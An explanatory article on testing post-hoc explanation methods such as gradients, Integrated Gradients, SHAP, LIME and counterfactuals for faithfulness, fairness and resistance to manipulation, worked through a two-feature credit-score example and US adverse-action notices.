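# Testing post-hoc explanation methods for faithfulness, fairness and resistance to manipulation

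## Post-hoc explanations and the three criteria

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that someone produces afterwards. People need such explanations because a neural network that scores loan applications or reads X-rays may contain millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from looking at them why the model gave a particular output. An explanation method takes the model and an input and returns something a person can use, such as a number for each feature of the input, a short set of rules, or a sentence. Some modellers avoid the problem by building a model small enough for people to understand directly, such as a points table with five entries. Post-hoc methods are for everyone else, including people who had no say in the model's design.

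*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three ways an explanation could help a refused loan applicant. It could help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change before applying again. A doctor can check an explanation against the patient. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can weigh that list against what they know and overrule the model. Developers use explanations to look for faults. If a hospital's data happen to link patient ID numbers to diagnoses, a model can exploit the link and still score well on held-out data, but an explanation that puts the ID number at the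 top of its list lets them see the leak. Auditors and regulators, who often work outside the company that runs the model, want to check it for safety and discrimination.

These users can tolerate different mistakes. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that a loan applicant who acts on a listed feature needs the decision to change, so a falsely listed feature harms the applicant. A scientist who searches a model of protein interactions for new ideas would rather discard some false leads than miss a true one.

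### A credit score with two features

One small model makes it possible to check every method by hand. A lender computes the score f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the applicant's income in tens of thousands of pounds above the population average and x₂ is the number of years in the current job. The applicant has x = (1, 4) and scores 7. The population averages are (0, 3.5), so the average score is 3.5. This model is simple enough to understand without a post-hoc explanation, so if explanation methods disagree here, the complexity of neural networks cannot be the cause.

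### Methods that give each feature a number

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. The cheapest comes from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers. A network's score for a class is a highly non-linear function of the pixels, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

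S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the derivative of S with respect to the pixels at I₀.

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient w. Ranking the pixels by the size of their entries in w produces a picture called a saliency map. The gradient of the credit score is (3, 1) for every applicant.

A gradient can be a misleading explanation because it describes a function only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which implies that x contributes nothing, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

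Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, giving xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. For the applicant this gives (3, 4), and the job now outranks income. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the reversal with two investments. Capital in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and an investor puts 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂. The gradient is about ten times larger for x₂, so the next dollar should go there. But gradient times input attributes 105,000 dollars of the final capital to x₁ and only 10,000 to x₂, which correctly describes where the money came from.

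Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat stretch by looking at the whole way up to it. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the features being absent, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

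In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. For the flattening function, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the function's output. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

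Attributions depend heavily on the baseline. With baseline (0, 0) the applicant's attributions are (3, 4); with the population averages as baseline they are (3, 0.5). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how large the effect can be using f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With baseline (1, 0), the second feature gets all the attribution because only its value differs from the baseline. The axioms behind Integrated Gradients also do not make it the one correct method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give new proofs of uniqueness, but each holds only for a stated set of axioms and a stated class of methods.

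SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known. Feature i's contribution to S is the change in v when i joins. SHAP averages that change over every subset of the other features, with weights that treat all orders of arrival as equally likely:

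φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

If the two features are independent, v for this applicant is the average score, 3.5, when neither feature is known. It is 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 when only income is known, 0 + 4 = 4 when only the job is known, and 7 when both are known. Income adds 3 points and the job adds 0.5, whichever is learned first, so the SHAP values are (3, 0.5). They sum to the 3.5 points that separate this applicant from the average. For any linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), its weight times its difference from the mean.

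Non-linear models in general have no shortcut that simple. Using the formula directly requires v for all 2ⁿ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software often samples subsets instead. For models built from decision trees, however, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values without going through every subset. The words "to expect" also leave open how to fill in the unknown features. One version of SHAP uses values from other people regardless of the known features, which can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the job. Such an input is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike those the model was trained on or receives in use. Another version draws only on people who share the known values. The two versions generally give different results when features are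 correlated, as income and years of work usually are.

| Method | Attribution to (x₁, x₂) | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | change in score per extra unit of the feature |
| Gradient times input | (3, 4) | contribution to the score, compared with an input of zeros |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 4) | the same |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 3.5) | (3, 0.5) | contribution to the gap between this applicant and the average |
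| SHAP | (3, 0.5) | the same |

The gradient and SHAP rank income first, while gradient times input ranks the job first. Every entry is calculated correctly. An applicant who wants to raise their score needs the gradient, and one who wonders why they scored above the average needs SHAP. So even for a fully transparent model, "which feature mattered more?" has no answer until someone specifies the comparison. Methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller number. Shapley averaging splits the credit evenly, because the minimum is zero whenever either number is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

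### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits one around a single input:

1. Describe the input as a row of switches. For a text, each switch is a word, present or absent; for an image, each is a patch, visible or greyed out.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of switches turned off.
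3. Run the model f on every copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy z by its closeness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
5. Fit a linear model g, with at most K non-zero coefficients, that minimises Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is the row of switches for z.

The coefficients of g are the explanation, and its fidelity is how closely g's predictions match f's. The weights make this fidelity local, so g may not match f on inputs further away. The switches also limit what LIME can express. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no combination of visible and hidden patches will show that the tone is the reason, because the tone is everywhere in the image. For the credit score, switches that set a feature to zero give coefficients of 3 and 4, while a linear surrogate fitted to small numerical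 changes in the features recovers 3 and 1. Lundberg and Lee connected LIME to SHAP by proving that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when it uses one particular weighting and no penalty for complexity.

The methods also need different kinds of access to the model. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), which presents a software framework for comparing explanation methods, notes that LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs, while the gradient methods require its gradients but no repeated queries. An outside auditor who can only submit applications and read the scores therefore cannot use the gradient methods.

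A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex model across all its inputs. The modeller collects inputs from the whole population, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a shallow decision tree or a list of if-then rules to those outputs rather than to the true outcomes. The modeller then checks on fresh inputs how often the two models agree. The surrogate is short enough to print on a page, but its agreement with the complex model is an average. A tree that matches the lender's model for 95 applicants in 100 may give a different output for the applicant who asks for an explanation.

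### Counterfactual explanations and self-explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues offer the model sentence: the bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and an income of £45,000 would have secured it. To find such a change, they keep the model fixed and search for a new input x′ that reaches the desired output y′ while staying near the original:

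minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The search starts with a modest λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the population. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only one or two features. Suppose the lender approves scores of 10 and above, and an applicant who scores 7 could reach 10 by earning £10,000 more or staying in the job three years longer. The longer stay counts as the nearer change if three years is smaller relative to the typical variation in time in a job than £10,000 is relative to the typical variation in income. Otherwise the raise does. Wachter and colleagues often prefer to give several counterfactuals, because the nearest one may be out of the person's reach. Counterfactuals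 also reveal only some of what a decision depends on. If the search changes an applicant's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

Large language models can also produce self-explanations, which are their own statements of why they gave an answer and need no separate algorithm. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) give the example of a model that rejects a résumé for a senior software job. When asked for the smallest edit that would reverse its answer, the model gives a counterfactual self-explanation by replacing a biology degree with one in computer science. It can also list the words it needed to answer, which imitates an attribution, or return the text with those words blacked out, which Madsen and colleagues call a redaction. *Investigating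 Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same three forms. Free-form reasons are also common, but they are harder to check.

A language model uses the same weights to produce its answer and its explanation, so in principle the explanation could draw on whatever produced the answer. It doesn't have to, because the model can write a fluent reason by imitating the reasons people give. Integrated Gradients, by contrast, can't return anything without evaluating the model's gradients.

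### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that researchers often conflated the two, and argued that this is dangerous. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce sensible reasons, but nothing guarantees that they match the classifier's computation. A judge using a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend would at least be wary of a garbled explanation, but not of one that is plausible and unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case of all.

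Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Measuring whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though every highlight misreports what the model used. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and the pursuit of it as an ethical issue.

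The attributions (3, 1), (3, 4) and (3, 0.5) are each faithful to a different fact about the credit model. The statement that the score ignores income is unfaithful, even if a loan officer who values steady employment finds it the most convincing of the four.

Fidelity is an incomplete measure of faithfulness. Suppose that a third figure, the average income in the applicant's postcode, rises and falls exactly with x₁. A surrogate built on postcode income and job would match every score in the population while citing a feature that the lender's model never uses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and every test is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation loses information by simplifying,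 so it will always be unfaithful for some input. They recommend that evaluators ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of treating single counterexamples as decisive.

### Fair explanations and fair decisions

Explanation fairness means explanations are equally good for different groups of people. Subhash and colleagues call the general property homogeneity. Agarwal and colleagues define fairness as the absence of group disparities in faithfulness or stability. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measures fairness with two fidelity gaps, the gap between the overall average and the worst-served group, and the average gap between groups.

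A surrogate might agree with a lender's model for 95% of applicants in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and for 80% of the remaining tenth. Its overall fidelity would be 93.5%, which few would question. Fidelity for the smaller group would be 13.5 points below that average and 15 points below the larger group's, and one in five of the smaller group's members would get an explanation of a decision the model did not make.

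The fairness criterion applies to the explanations, not to the decisions they explain. A lender that openly deducts two points from every applicant of one nationality discriminates, but an explanation method that accurately reports the deduction to everyone is still fair in this sense. Conversely, a lender might approve two groups at the same rate, for good reasons, but give one of them worse explanations. An evaluator who finds one kind of unfairness therefore still doesn't know whether the other is present.

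### Manipulation and instability

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. People rely on it without noticing. For example, two nearly identical applicants who compare the reasons they were given expect those reasons to be nearly identical too. Subhash and colleagues found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability, and some even call it fidelity. Instability can arise without manipulation. If a model's output curves sharply, its gradients change a lot between similar inputs, and some methods produce explanations that change faster than the model's output does.

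Manipulation is a deliberate change to an input, a model or an explainer's settings that makes the explanation misleading. It can exploit instability, for example when an adversary alters an image imperceptibly so that the explanation changes to one the adversary chose. But a stable explanation can also be manipulated. Suppose a lender wants to hide how heavily its score rewards long service in a job. An applicant's time in their job contributes 0.5 points when measured against the average applicant, but 4 points when measured against someone who has just started. If the lender reports only the first figure, the arithmetic is correct and the explanation is perfectly stable, but the choice of baseline makes it misleading. The lender's purpose distinguishes this from an innocent choice of baseline, and no stability score can detect that purpose.

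### How the criteria depend on one another

Explanation fairness is measured by the fidelity gap, which is the difference in fidelity scores between groups. The gap therefore doesn't reflect anything the scores fail to detect, such as the postcode surrogate's wrong feature. It is also zero when a method is equally useless for every group.

Faithfulness and stability can conflict. A method that gave every loan applicant the same explanation would be perfectly stable, however the lender's model made its decisions. If the model switches to a different rule at an income of £40,000, two applicants a few pounds either side of that threshold should get different explanations, and a method that hides the difference becomes more stable by misreporting the model.

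Manipulation can undermine the evaluator's other results. Findings of high faithfulness and small gaps between groups apply only to the model and settings tested. If the owner prepared these specially for the test, the findings may not hold for the model used to decide on loans.

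## Deciding what question an explanation must answer

An evaluator has to decide what people should learn from an explanation before measuring how faithful it is. The two-feature credit score had three correct attributions, (3, 1), (3, 4) and (3, 0.5), and each would fail a test built for one of the others. Measures proposed for general use have the same problem. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) demonstrate this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, using a model with four yes-or-no features. The input has all four features and scores 20 points. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. The table compares three attributions for this input on three published measures.

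| Attribution | Its top two features | Mean squared error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Points lost when the top two go (higher is better) | Points lost when only the top two stay (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 19 | 14 |

Each attribution in the table scores best on one of three measures, which researchers call infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two measures because features 1 and 2 are worth only one point without the other two features. Every number in the table is correct, so more careful measurement would not settle which attribution is best, since that depends partly on the choice of measure.

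### Three choices behind a faithfulness score

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness score down into three choices. For an explanation e of an input x, and a model with score s, they write

Faith(e; x, s) = A [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

The distribution ν determines the comparisons, which are the other inputs the evaluator will run the model on. The rule ℓ scores the model's response to each comparison, giving a higher score when the response supports the explanation. The function A combines these scores, usually by averaging them and sometimes by computing a correlation.

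Suppose a lender explains a refusal by naming the applicant's income. To test whether the refusal depended on income, an evaluator could swap in an approved applicant's income and check whether the score rises a lot. To test whether the income was enough for a refusal, they could keep it, change everything else, and check whether the score barely moves. If the model gives its lowest score to anyone with either a low income or a recent bankruptcy, then for an applicant with both, "income" fails the first test and passes the second. The evaluator also has to decide how strict to be. If they average over many replacement incomes, the explanation can pass the first test even when a few of them leave the score unchanged. If they use the worst case, it fails.

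Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some measures test whether the attributions predict changes in the score. Others test whether altering the named features changes the score, and the rest test whether those features alone are enough to maintain it.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures disagree because researchers share a concept of faithfulness that leaves open what an explanation asserts, not because they mean different things by faithfulness or measure the same quantity with different errors. A list of important words, for example, can be read in more than one way. One reader may think the prediction depends on those words, and another that those words would have been enough to produce it. Nobody can check the list for accuracy until someone picks a reading. If the disagreement came from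 measurement error, an evaluator could look for the most accurate measure or average several, but on this account averaging would only mix answers to different questions.

Shanklin and colleagues make a persuasive case for the eight measures, but partly because their framework admits only measures that an evaluator can compute from the model's scores on chosen inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation disagrees about what faithfulness means, and the framework excludes that person's measure. It also excludes tests that retrain the model. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and to explanations that select a set of features.

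### Comparing people who receive the same reason

The comparisons do not have to be altered copies of one input. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, compare each input with others that the model meets in use. Let f(x) be the model's decision and e(x) the explanation, and draw x′ at random from the inputs in use. They define two quantities:

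consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is also true of x′ )

Averaging each over all x gives a score for the whole system. This sufficiency is a different quantity from the measure of the same name in the table above.

Suppose 100 applicants earn less than £20,000. The lender approves 20 of them and refuses 80. It tells 60 of the refused applicants that the reason was "income below £20,000" and gives the other 20 a different reason. Everyone given the income reason got the same decision, so its consistency is 100%. But the reason is true of all 100 applicants, and the lender refused only 80 of them, so its sufficiency is 80%. A refused applicant who has an approved colleague on the same salary would see that an income below £20,000 does not always lead to refusal.

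For a decision tree that imitates a model, the two quantities are equal, because the explanation is the path to a leaf and is true only of the inputs in that leaf. For attributions, it is often unclear which other inputs an explanation is true of, so Dasgupta and colleagues consider only consistency. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its values add up to the output minus a constant, so two applicants with identical values must have identical outputs. LIME and the gradient are not perfectly consistent. For example, the credit score's gradient is (3, 1) for everybody, so its consistency is 50% if the lender approves half its applicants, even though an applicant who wants a higher score needs exactly that gradient.

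SHAP's perfect result may also mean little in practice. Its explanations are long lists of decimals that two applicants rarely share, so there may be nobody to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that an evaluator cannot verify faithfulness from samples unless many inputs share an explanation. They also point out that the scores depend on where people use the model. For example, an explanation of an animal recogniser can ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

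### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law narrows these choices but leaves some open. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. Regulation B implements this duty, and its official interpretation requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In effect, the reasons must be faithful to the lender's model. The law does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or prescribe one method for choosing the reasons.

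Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors.
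4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show that naming the largest shares amounts to maximising a faithfulness score of the form they use. The procedure therefore includes an evaluation, and they ask whether the law and its purposes justify two of the choices in that evaluation.

A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. One of the example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Congress also wanted notices to teach applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with someone who passed easily shows this poorly. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but its illustration uses the 75th percentile on every predictor. With that reference, the notice could cite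 a factor on which the applicant already matches many approved people.

However, different references near the threshold can give different reasons for the same denial. Suppose the two-feature lender approves scores of 10 and above, and an applicant at (1, 4) scores 7. Applicants at (2, 4) and (1, 7) both score exactly 10, but the whole shortfall of 3 points comes from income when the first is the reference and from time in the job when the second is. Averaging over the people just above the threshold, as in the official example, avoids an arbitrary choice of reference, but it makes an applicant's reasons depend partly on who else applied.

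The other choice is how to treat factors that act together, and Shanklin and colleagues find no answer in the law. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But fixing either the short history or the high credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either factor on the notice. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

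Ranking factors by how much it would help to fix each one alone fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either factor. Shapley values split joint effects to avoid counting the same points twice, and a lender that uses them has to argue that this matters more than pointing applicants to the most useful correction. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choices of ℓ and A in this case to future work.

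### Why SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot tell applicants what to change

Applicants who read a notice often want to know something specific, such as whether their score would rise if they earned more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, taking a positive attribution to income as a yes is no better than guessing.

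The theorem covers methods with two properties. One is completeness, which takes this form when the baseline is a distribution μ:

Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

Suppose a model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). A method is linear if its attribution to feature j equals the attribution it would give for fⱼ alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does the usual version of SHAP, which fills in unknown features independently of the known ones.

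A user can misread a correct attribution even when the model has only one feature. Let f(x) = x² − x and x = 1, with baseline values of 0.8 and −0.8 equally likely. The output at x = 1 is 0, and the outputs at the two baseline values are −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the output minus this average, so with one feature every complete method returns 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. A user who reads the minus sign as "more x lowers the output" is wrong. The slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = 1, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11. The attribution correctly shows that the output is below the baseline average, but the user wanted to know how increasing x would change the output.

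To state the general result, suppose a user wants to know whether the score rises or falls with income within some distance δ of the applicant's current income. The user sees only the attributions and applies some rule, possibly with an element of chance, to answer "rises" or "falls". Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of answering "rises" across all the models in which the score rises. Sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" across all the models in which the score falls. For any complete and linear method and any rule,

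specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin achieves ½ and ½, and always answering "falls" achieves 0 and 1. Both reach the bound without attributions, so a user can't do better than guessing by using them.

The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but receive the same attribution. Suppose the baseline is one person who earns £30,000 less than the applicant, and the question is about income changes of up to £10,000. Near the applicant's income, model A's score rises by 1 point per £10,000 and model B's falls by 1 point. Both models score the applicant 7. At £10,000 less, A gives 6 and B gives 8. Each model's score can then follow a straight line to 2 at the baseline. Income now gets an attribution of 7 − 2 = 5 in both models, so no rule based only on this attribution can tell them apart. If the rule outputs "falls" with probability t, its sensitivity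 is at most t and its specificity at most 1 − t. By changing the slope of the outer line, Bilodeau and colleagues can give either model any attribution they like. Linearity lets them do this for one feature without affecting the others.

The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, where the construction alters the model. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to contain the altered versions. Neural networks built from ReLU units can represent any piecewise linear function, so networks of reasonable size meet this second requirement.

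### How often the attributions fail in practice

Training may rarely produce the models that a worst-case theorem relies on, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average. They take the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and consider the point x = 1. For baselines like the one above, a complete and linear method gets the sign wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. With n = 2 and baseline values of ±0.8, the sign is wrong when a lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, or in about 31% of draws.

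They then tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit approval, chess endings, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone. Three were sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They used the attributions to answer two questions about a feature. The first was whether raising or lowering it gave the higher average output. The second was whether the output was unusually sensitive to it, as a user would ask about a watermark on an X-ray. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example, varied the feature by up to 10% of its range, and ran the network on every copy. They tried 40 cut-offs for turning attributions into answers and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

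SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of all zeros generally did worse than one that set every feature to its minimum, though both were often near chance. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than chance on some tabular datasets and no better on others. On images, every method was close to chance.

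The results for tabular data are more informative than those for images, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature, and few users want to know what one pixel does. A test on patches of an image might have given different results. The experiments also used fairly small networks, and the gradient may do well on tabular data because those networks are nearly linear close to each example.

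### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose a user wants to know whether a feature matters at all within a distance δ. They pick n values at random in that range, run the model on each, and conclude that it matters if the output moves. If the feature has no effect, the output never moves, so specificity is 1. If the feature can move the output by at least ε, and the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, then

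sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, and five queries detect it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For a watermark of ten pixels under the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. An auditor who pays for each query, or a loan applicant who can apply only once, needs a method that uses fewer. Bilodeau and colleagues mention several more efficient search methods, but nobody has proved which tasks those methods are reliable for.

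The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose local behaviour all these methods recover exactly. It also does not apply to the gradient, LIME or SmoothGrad, which are not both complete and linear. For small enough changes to a feature, the gradient shows perfectly whether the output responds, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail because they depend on outputs far from the input. The proof also does not cover the version of SHAP that draws unknown features only from people who share the known values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it but leave that to future work.

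The theorem also does not cover users who want to know how an applicant came to differ from the baseline. The lender asked this question in the Wells Fargo procedure, where completeness is useful because it makes the reasons add up to the whole shortfall. Completeness also guarantees SHAP's perfect consistency.

### Conflicts with continuity and with logical reasons

An applicant who wants advice might also expect people in nearly the same position to get nearly the same advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that this consistency conflicts with giving the right advice. As Bilodeau and colleagues summarise the result, any attribution method whose output changes continuously with the input can fail to give the right advice near points where that advice switches direction.

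Suppose a model approves anyone with x at or above 1, or at or below −1, and applicants can change x by at most 1. Someone at 0.1 can succeed only by raising x, and someone at −0.1 only by lowering it. If the sign of the attribution tells applicants which way to change x, it must be positive at 0.1 and negative at −0.1. If the attribution is also continuous in x, it must be zero somewhere between those points. An applicant there gets no advice, even though at least one direction would work.

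This conflict is narrower and easier to handle than the one in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which shows that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at any input. A lender can give up continuity and let its advice change abruptly where the right advice does. Or it can replace the single signed number with a list of every route that works, much as Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals.

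Huang and Marques-Silva raised a different objection in 2024, showing that SHAP can rank features misleadingly in models with yes-or-no features. For example, suppose a lender's model first checks whether the applicant has a job. If so, it approves anyone with a good income and ignores savings. If not, it approves anyone with good savings and ignores income. Consider an applicant with a job, a good income and good savings. If an unknown feature is equally likely to be yes or no, the SHAP values are 0.375 for income, 0.125 for savings and 0 for the job, even though the model checks the job first.

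SHAP ranks the job last, although the job determined which rule the model applied, and gives savings some credit, although the model never used this applicant's savings. This ranking misleads someone who wants the facts that guarantee approval. A job and a good income together guarantee it, but a good income alone does not. SHAP values measure average changes in the expected output, and zero is the correct average for the job, because having one helps people with a good income and poor savings, hurts people with the reverse, and makes no difference on average. The ranking is therefore defensible for users who want an average, but an evaluator whose users want guarantees should test for guarantees, as Dasgupta and colleagues' sufficiency measure does.

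### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Everything so far concerns one trained model. Lenders retrain their models, though, and a new model can rank the features differently even if it is just as accurate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values across a dataset. They define three properties:

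- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution to j is larger.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up, which is what completeness means in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

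No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two of the possible models order some pair of features in opposite ways. Suppose model A gives income a larger attribution than debt, and model B does the reverse. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say income above debt. A stable ranking must then keep that order for model B, but a ranking faithful to B must place debt above income, which is a contradiction.

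Caraker and colleagues call the assumption about opposite orders the Rashomon property and argue that correlated features make it almost unavoidable. If two features carry the same information and training involves some randomness, the model will rely on one feature in some runs and on the other in the rest.

They also verified the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The full project contains 305 theorems and lemmas, and writing it exposed two inconsistencies in their original axioms. The main theorem uses no axioms beyond the Rashomon property. The check adds little confidence in a four-line proof, and Lean cannot establish that any particular lender's models have the Rashomon property, because that is an empirical matter.

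Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 models on each with XGBoost, a program for building ensembles of decision trees. A dataset counted as unstable if, for any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. By that standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

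The survey counts a dataset as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, including a pair that barely affects the output, so datasets with many features have many chances to qualify. The survey therefore does not show that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, although the paper's introduction suggests it does. Caraker and colleagues believe the true rate is higher because their survey would miss some unstable pairs, but they give its power to detect them as 60% in one place and 32% in another.

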